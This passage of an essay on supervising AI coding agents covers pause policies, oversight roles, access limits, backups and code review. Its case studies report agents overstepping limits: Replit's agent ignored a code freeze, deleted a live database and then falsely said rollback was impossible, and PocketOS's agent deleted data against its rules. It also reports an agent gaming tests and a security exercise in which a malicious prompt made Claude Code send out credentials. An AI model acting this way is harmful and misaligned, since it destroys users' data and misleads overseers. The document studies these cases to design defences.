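Real work exposes failures that tests miss, as Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 did. Mowshowitz is sceptical of much of Anthropic's reasoning about risk, but he agrees that an internal pilot is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

If nobody reads the logs, the record will look clean and the trial period will teach the company very little. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months, and Mowshowitz cites them in response to Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Before the software company keeps its agent on trial, it should write down which failures it is looking for, how it would detect them, and when the trial ends. Otherwise the trial can easily become permanent use that nobody decided on.

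Withdrawing a system also has drawbacks, and can make things less safe. If the system is a coding agent, the programmers who take over its work will introduce defects of their own and have less time for other things, such as fixing old security holes. This is a sound argument for keeping the agent when it really is better than the alternative, but a company can make the argument look stronger by letting the alternative get worse. If the company can't do without the agent because nobody else remembers how the billing system works, that is a reason to train somebody, but only a weak reason to tolerate the agent's breaches.

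### The arguments against

The people harmed by a failure are often not the people who benefit from the agent. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part in a test. This can also distort the weekly calculation. Suppose the software company would pay only $500,000 of the $2 million, and its customers would bear the rest. At a 5% weekly risk, the company would gain an average of $19,000 a week, while the company and its customers together would lose $56,000. The weekly risk at which the company breaks even would rise from 2.2% to 8.8%.

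A company can answer this objection by counting all the harm, whoever suffers it, and can make that answer credible by promising customers compensation in their contracts. Compensation works for a lost week of sales but less well for leaked medical records, which no payment can make private again. A supervisor should therefore treat some harms as reasons to forbid a use altogether.

A related objection is that the people who benefit from the system also judge its risk. One example is Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk from automating research, partly because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to measure this, so the conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated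 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Asking Anthropic's researchers has some value, because few people know better whether a model can do their job. Insiders can also be frank, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts in its August report that it did not have to disclose. But 16 people is a small sample, and all of them worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer. The problem has probably grown since. In August Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models, Axios reported.

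Insiders are good witnesses, then, but someone else should have a say in the verdict.

### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

A company can also try to settle the decision in advance by promising to stop if certain conditions arise. Anthropic made such a promise and gave up much of it in February 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level without those safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

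Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026).

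Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It clarified in April that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

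Critics object to the change itself as well as to the new terms. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written by an insider who had pushed for the new policy, replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise its commitments, including when other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader noted that an earlier description of such commitments promised delay "if needed", and argued that it would be odd to read this as excusing a company whenever its rivals did not delay.

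Mowshowitz expects AI companies to revise any threshold that a model crosses in a way they consider harmless. He thinks they should honour the threshold anyway, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't count. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

Anthropic's argument is strong for the risks it addresses, because a catastrophe caused by a rival's model would harm everyone, including the people a pause was meant to protect. It is much weaker for an ordinary company's agent. If the software company stops its agent from deleting customers' data, those customers are safer whatever other software companies do. A rule such as "withdraw the agent if it knowingly breaks a restriction on live data" should therefore have no exception for competition. Competitors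 will almost always be using agents, so the exception would almost always apply.

### Who should decide

The decision needs three parties: a named owner, a person who can stop the agent and does not gain from its output, and an outside auditor. At the software company, the owner might be the engineering manager whose team uses the agent. The manager knows the work and should propose how to use the agent, keep the record, and sign the decision. They also have targets to meet, so someone else must be able to overrule them.

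The head of security could have that power, provided nobody judges the security team by the number of changes the company ships. They should be able to stop the agent immediately, without first proving it is dangerous. A useful rule is that either person can tighten a restriction alone, but both must agree to loosen one. An unnecessary restriction on live-database changes costs the company $4,400 a week, far less than a $2 million mistake.

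Anthropic's arrangements separate these roles only partly. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks. This is a good exception, since that argument most needs an independent check. But in ordinary cases, one of the two people who decide is a chief executive with a strong interest in the models' success.

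Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Smaller companies could easily copy this, and they have reason to, because the programmer who notices that the agent has started to skip its tests may well work for the manager who wants to keep the agent.

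Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Its income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic hiring it. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and the reviewers publish their findings, including any disagreements. However, Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review in other cases but did not for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

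Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. An auditor of the coding agent should also read a sample of the raw logs, count the incidents again, and assess whether the stated reasons for keeping the agent still hold.

An outside test can reveal risks that a developer's own test doesn't, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's test, the model never went beyond its authorised target. But the UK AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations, Mint reports. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives rates of 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity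 classifiers switched off. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed, but a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have underestimated the risk.

### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

An auditor who visits an AI company once a year sees what the company has prepared, whereas an embedded evaluator would work inside it, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

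The pledges are voluntary, and whether they make evaluators truly independent depends on details such as who pays them and who can remove them. On 19 October Anthropic added a related goal to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them, give them the access they need and protect their independence. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress against them.

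The power to publish matters as much as access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator inside the company will see far more confidential material than METR did, so the contract should specify in advance which findings the company may withhold and who settles disputes. The software company should ask its own auditor for the same kind of agreement and let the auditor report directly to the board, so that an unfavorable report doesn't have to go through the manager who wants to keep the agent.

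## Limiting what the system can reach and change

Keeping the coding agent off the live database costs the software company $4,400 a week. The company gets little for that money if the agent can still log in and only its instructions forbid it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

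A company can usually do more to limit the damage from an incident than to make one less likely. If the coding agent has a 5% chance each week of causing a $2 million incident, the average loss is $100,000 a week. Suppose nearly all of the $2 million comes from permanently losing customers' data, and that with a working backup the company would lose only $20,000 to a few hours of disruption. The average loss would then be $1,000 a week. The company can test its backup in an afternoon, but it would need years of use without a serious incident to show that incidents are rare enough.

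### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

An instruction is text that the model reads along with the user's request, the files and any error messages, and it affects what the agent is likely to do. An enforced limit is built into the system the agent connects to, so it applies whatever the agent has concluded about its task. For example, if the agent's database account can read but not delete, the database rejects every deletion the agent attempts.

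In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary work. Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Training may not help much here, because the request came from the agent's legitimate user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. The only reliable defences were to block the outgoing connection or keep the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

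Screening by a second AI model is stronger than an instruction, but it is not a hard limit. Anthropic's screening for Claude Code stops about 83% of the agent's actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and the other 17% go ahead.

Enforced limits can also fail, often because someone set them in the wrong place. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that an attacker could get data out of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, through an internet address on the approved list. The filter worked as designed, but approving the address also approved everything an agent could do there. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up well across its products and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. A smaller company should probably use the permission system its database already has rather than build its own.

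### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. SaaStr recounts that he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

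The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits that this possibility never occurred to its team. The freeze was also only a request, since Replit offered no way to enforce one.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. This was false. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself, and he told the magazine that he would now challenge such a claim. SaaStr calls the claim deceptive, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, so it may have been wrong rather than deceptive. Either way, an owner who believed the claim might have given up on data that still existed. People should therefore be able to find instructions for restoring data without asking the agent.

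Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). He also announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Changes now go to the development database, and a developer has to move them to the live one manually, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now also runs the two kinds of database on different infrastructure.

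SaaStr considers the separation the most important fix and believes it would have prevented the deletion. It doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. Its assessment seems right, because the separation protects live data even when the agent ignores the freeze, whereas a planning mode protects the data only while someone has the mode switched on.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February that Kiro was responsible, and Amazon disputed this.

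Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had asked Kiro, Amazon's AI agent, to make some changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one source as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. A senior AWS employee called such outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

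Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also denied the newspaper's claim that AI tools had caused a second AWS outage.

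Amazon's explanation depends on the permissions of the employee operating the agent. Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, and that the agent had its operator's permissions.

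Both accounts have weaknesses as evidence. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, while Amazon sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its staff to use it weekly. Amazon never published its internal report, and its public statement does not explain how engineers restored the service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the statement neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted the environment.

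A supervisor doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an account without permission to delete the environment would have stopped the agent whether its own decision or the employee's excessive permissions were to blame. Amazon now requires a colleague to review any access to live systems, which also works in either case. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all, with or without AI.

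The dispute does matter for the likelihood of failure. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer might hold those permissions for years without ever trying to fix a fault by deleting the whole environment. If an agent tries this more often, permissions that were tolerable for the engineer are too broad for the agent, and it should not inherit them. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has publicly described one of its March 2026 retail outages in similar terms, saying that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have.

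### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the service used for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

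Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the rules were in its context. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

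The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab writes in Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and restored all of PocketOS's data. Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday, according to eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes Company's Entire Database* (2026).

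Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface, which software uses, took effect at once. Railway's main fix was to apply the 48-hour delay to both. It now also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware read the response as an admission of some fault.

Railway had some warning. Another customer asked for help on its support forum, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent.

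Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full authority and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since project tokens limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not say that they also limit what it can do there. A narrower token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

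### Drawing up the limits

The software company should start by listing every action its agent could take with its access, including actions nobody would ask for. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, so a list of what its task required would not have included deleting live data. The list has to cover every credential on the machine where the agent runs, whatever the credential was created for.

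The next step is to sort the actions by the harm they could do and how easily the company could undo them. For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | How to undo it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the program | Low | Discard the copy | None |
| Run tests on invented data | Low | Rebuild the test database | None |
| Put a change into the live product | Medium | Return to the previous version | A person approves it |
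| Read customers' records | High if they leak | Impossible after a leak | No access |
| Change the live database | High | Restore a backup, losing recent data | Programmers do it |
| Delete live data or backups | Very high | May be impossible | No access, and a delay for everyone else |

An agent with read-only access to a database is much safer than one that can write to it, and Anthropic is willing to deploy read-only agents far more broadly. But an agent that can read customer records could still leak them, and a leak can't be undone. The coding agent can do most of its testing on invented records, so it doesn't need to read real ones for that work.

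The company should then remove any access the work doesn't require. The agent should have its own account, so that supervisors can restrict or cancel its access without locking out a programmer. Claude Cowork, for example, gets a temporary token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's own. The user's credentials never enter the isolated machine where Cowork's code runs. Cowork also has a setting that lets the agent read and edit a folder's files but not delete them. Test systems should not be able to connect to live ones.

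Some irreversible actions will remain necessary, and a person should approve each of them. The connected system has to enforce the approval, because the AI may not follow an instruction to "ask first". Crane proposes that the person type the name of whatever they are about to delete, or confirm by text message or email. Confirming by message is better because an agent can type a name, but it works only if the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox. The approval request should describe the consequences in plain words. Anthropic points out that an office worker cannot be expected to judge a programming command, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead.

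A delay like Railway's can help even when nobody has approved the action, because the deletion can be undone until the delay ends. It works only if somebody notices before then, so the system should alert someone whenever it schedules a deletion.

### Testing the backups

A backup protects the company only if the coding agent cannot delete it along with the original. The company should keep at least one copy with a different provider or at a different site, under credentials that are not stored on the agent's machine. The agent at PocketOS could delete the backups along with the original data, and PocketOS recovered using copies it hadn't known about.

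Other customers cannot count on getting their data back as PocketOS did. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

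The only convincing test of a backup is to restore it. Once a month, the software company could restore its latest copy to a separate system, compare the number of records with the live database, and time the process. This would show how much recent data it would lose in a real failure. If the company makes a copy every night, it could lose up to a day of customers' orders. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which avoids most of that loss by returning a database to any moment in a stored period.

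Rehearsing a restoration also helps staff find problems before an emergency. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring one backup removes any newer ones. Somebody in a hurry who picked the wrong date could destroy the copy they needed. Railway reduces this risk by keeping the previous volume and waiting for a person to review the restoration before it takes effect.

### What tight limits cost

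Limits slow the work. Programmers at the software company now have to make 100 database changes a week themselves, and a fault in the live service may take longer to fix if the agent can't look at the live data. Isolation also introduces new faults. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it.

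Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Cowork's virtual machine shut out the security software that business customers use to inspect their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that isolates its agent should decide at the same time how to monitor it.

But a tight limit can save time when it replaces requests for permission. Claude Code originally asked its user before every command, edit and use of the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can freely read files and edit those in its workspace but has no network access by default, and requests fell by 84%. If the coding agent makes 20 requests for each of its 1,000 weekly changes, and each request takes a programmer 10 seconds, they take about 56 hours a week in total. An 84% reduction would bring that down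 to about 9 hours, and the programmers would approve fewer prompts without reading them.

The more serious problem is that people work around limits that annoy them. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster end up giving AI "a bit too much latitude". Broad access is also often the easiest kind to set up. Abdelwahab admits that PocketOS's token had more access than its job required because that was the easiest option. A policy that requires narrow permissions will achieve little if they take two days to get and broad ones take a minute.

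The software company should therefore make limited access quick to obtain. A programmer who needs the agent to do something unusual could ask the head of security for one extra permission that covers a single task and expires after an hour. The company should log these requests and read the log occasionally. If programmers keep asking for the same permission, the company can look for a safer way to provide what they need, such as a copy of the live database with the customers' details removed.

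## Checking the work before it is used

Limits on access can stop a coding agent from deleting the live database, but not from writing a change that overcharges customers, because writing changes is its job. The company has to find that kind of fault in a change before it goes live.

The agent's work is useful only if checking it costs less than doing it. Let *w* be the time a programmer would need to write a change, *c* the time needed to check one, and *f* the share of the agent's changes that fail the check, which a programmer then has to write from scratch. The agent saves time if:

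*c* + (*f* × *w*) < *w*

Suppose a change takes an hour to write and 20 minutes to check. The agent then saves time as long as fewer than two-thirds of its changes fail. If the code is unfamiliar and checking takes 50 minutes, the agent stops saving time once one change in six fails. At $75 an hour, the 40 minutes saved on a sound change are worth $50, which matches the earlier estimate of the company's savings per change.

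Checking takes little effort when good work is easy to recognise, as with a correctly sorted list. It takes much more when the checker has to repeat the work. For example, a summary of a long contract may omit an important clause, and the checker would have to read the whole contract to find out.

### Does AI save time once people have checked its work?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 of their own tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers recorded the time for the whole task, so the measured time should include checking and correcting what the AI wrote. They overestimated the AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

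That result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

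People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, although the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. METR (2026) separately analyzed seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on those tasks, which it described as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

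None of these figures measures how much time the software company's own agent saves. The company could find out by timing a few dozen changes from request to release, including review and repairs.

### Choosing what to review

The company could have a person review every change. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 changes a week takes 333 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight people. The reviewers catch 70% of the 20 defects, so 6 get through. A second, independent review of every change would catch 70% of those 6, leaving an average of 1.8, but would raise the total review time to 667 hours a week.

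Reviewing a random sample takes much less time but catches far fewer defects. A sample of 200 changes takes 67 hours to review, and reviewers would catch only about 2.8 of the week's 20 defects. A random sample is more useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, because nobody has chosen which changes go into it.

Review by risk concentrates effort where defects are likely to be. Suppose 16 of the 20 defects are in 200 changes that the company can identify as risky, such as those that affect billing or logins. Reviewing those twice and the other 800 once takes 400 hours. About 1.4 defects get through from the risky group (16 × 0.3 × 0.3) and 1.2 from the rest (4 × 0.3), or 2.6 in total.

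| What people review | Hours a week | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Everything once | 333 | 6 |
| Everything twice | 667 | 1.8 |
| A random 200 once | 67 | 17.2 |
| The riskiest 200 twice, the rest once | 400 | 2.6 |
| The riskiest 200 twice, the rest never | 133 | 5.4 |

The last option lets through slightly fewer defects than reviewing everything once, in 40% of the time.

Reviewing the other 800 changes is worthwhile mainly if it prevents serious incidents. At $75 an hour, reviewing them once costs $20,000 a week and catches 2.8 defects. Each escaped defect costs the company $1,000, so this saves only $2,800. The review would have to lower the weekly chance of a $2 million incident by 0.86 percentage points to pay for itself. A second review of the riskiest 200 changes costs $5,000 a week and catches 3.4 more defects, so it would have to lower that chance by only 0.08 points.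 The company should pay for that second review first.

### What could break the calculation

The company may be wrong about which changes are risky. If the chosen 200 contain only 4 of the 20 defects, as a random selection would on average, the 400-hour plan lets 5.2 through. If the company didn't review the other 800 at all, 16 defects would reach the product from that group alone. The company can guard against this by reviewing a random 100 of the supposedly safe changes each week. If the sorting works, reviewers should find about one defect every three weeks. If they regularly find more than one a week, the sorting has failed.

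Risky changes may also take longer to review. If they take 40 minutes each, the plan will require 533 hours instead of 400. The 70% catch rate may also fall as reviewers tire or get used to approving sound work.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two reviews are independent. Suppose 4 of the 20 defects break a billing rule that none of the programmers knows, and each reviewer catches 14 of the other 16. A single review still catches 70% of the defects, so nothing looks wrong. But a second review now leaves about 4.3 defects, instead of the 1.8 it would leave if the reviews were independent. Someone from the billing department might catch more of the remaining defects than another programmer would, even if they are worse at reading code.

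### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests cost little to run, so the company can run them on every change. They miss problems that nobody thought to test for. They are also less reliable when the agent writes both the program and its tests, because it can make the same mistake in both. For example, an agent asked for a discount on orders over $100 may misread this as $100 or more, then write a test that confirms the discount on an order of exactly $100. Someone else should write the important tests from the original request and store them where the agent can't edit them. Preventing edits matters more if the agent has exploited tests before, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

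A second AI system can also review changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed, but the reviewers were not told this. A bug counted as caught if it appeared among their five most serious comments.

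On the open-source changes, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had caught 47.7%. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had spotted before accepting the change and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards, which suggests that its blind spots only partly overlap with those of human reviewers. The overlap could be larger than the test shows, because the test can't include bugs that nobody has found.

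If an AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the 6 defects that get past the company's reviewers, about 2.1 would remain, and the company would not need another 333 hours of staff time. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a private company's code. AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on the large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere. Some relied on misleading descriptions of the change, which is a particular problem if the agent that wrote the description misreports its work.

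Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging the reviewer to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Their main measure is how many known bugs a reviewer finds, so it leaves out the time people lose on false alarms. They also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and did not save them time.

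An AI reviewer is most likely to share the author's blind spots when both are the same model. If a model wrongly believes that a function is safe, it will probably approve code that uses the function, whoever wrote the code. The benchmark provides little evidence about this danger because its changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote much of the code.

The company should therefore use a different model for review, preferably from another supplier, and give the reviewer the original request before it sees the author's explanation. Different models can still make the same mistakes, so the combination is worth testing. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build a benchmark from their own past bugs. The software company could include defects its agent introduced and count how many the reviewer catches.

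### When output grows faster than review

If the agent's output doubles to 2,000 changes a week and the reviewers still have 333 hours, they can review only half of the changes. If they pick that half at random, they see 20 of the 40 defects and catch 14. The other 26 get through, more than four times as many as before the output doubled.

A company faced this problem after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that it accepts into its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's progress, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among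 colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though developers chose when to adopt it, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company's total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

The company coped mainly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that still received written human comments did not move any faster. In 2026 the slowest tenth of them took at least about 73 hours from first draft to acceptance, compared with 63 hours before the increase.

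Quality did not visibly collapse as a result. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were not disproportionately busy with fixes after submitting AI-written code. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it had generous AI budgets and many new projects.

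Evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision. *On Autopilot? (2026)* found that most pull requests people produced with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. A supervisor shouldn't treat fast acceptance as a sign of quality, because it can mean that a change was simple or that nobody looked closely.

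*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how AI tools affect finished software. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After adopting tools up to and including autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

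The researchers attribute the difference to stages such as review, where people still limit the pace. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At any value below 1, even an unlimited supply of code would raise finished output by only a limited amount.

The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, so the number of releases may understate what developers delivered. Still, a company that judges its coding agent by the number of changes the agent writes will probably overestimate the benefit.

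### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents.

A note prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store.

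The Financial Times also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. Amazon also disputed the cause of the incidents, saying that only one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. As with the Kiro outage, Amazon emphasised what a person had done.

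The two accounts of the cause are partly compatible, because an engineer who takes an agent's advice and then writes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The main dispute is whether this happened once or was part of a pattern, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the additional senior reviews as fact, but they should count as a claim that was reported and denied.

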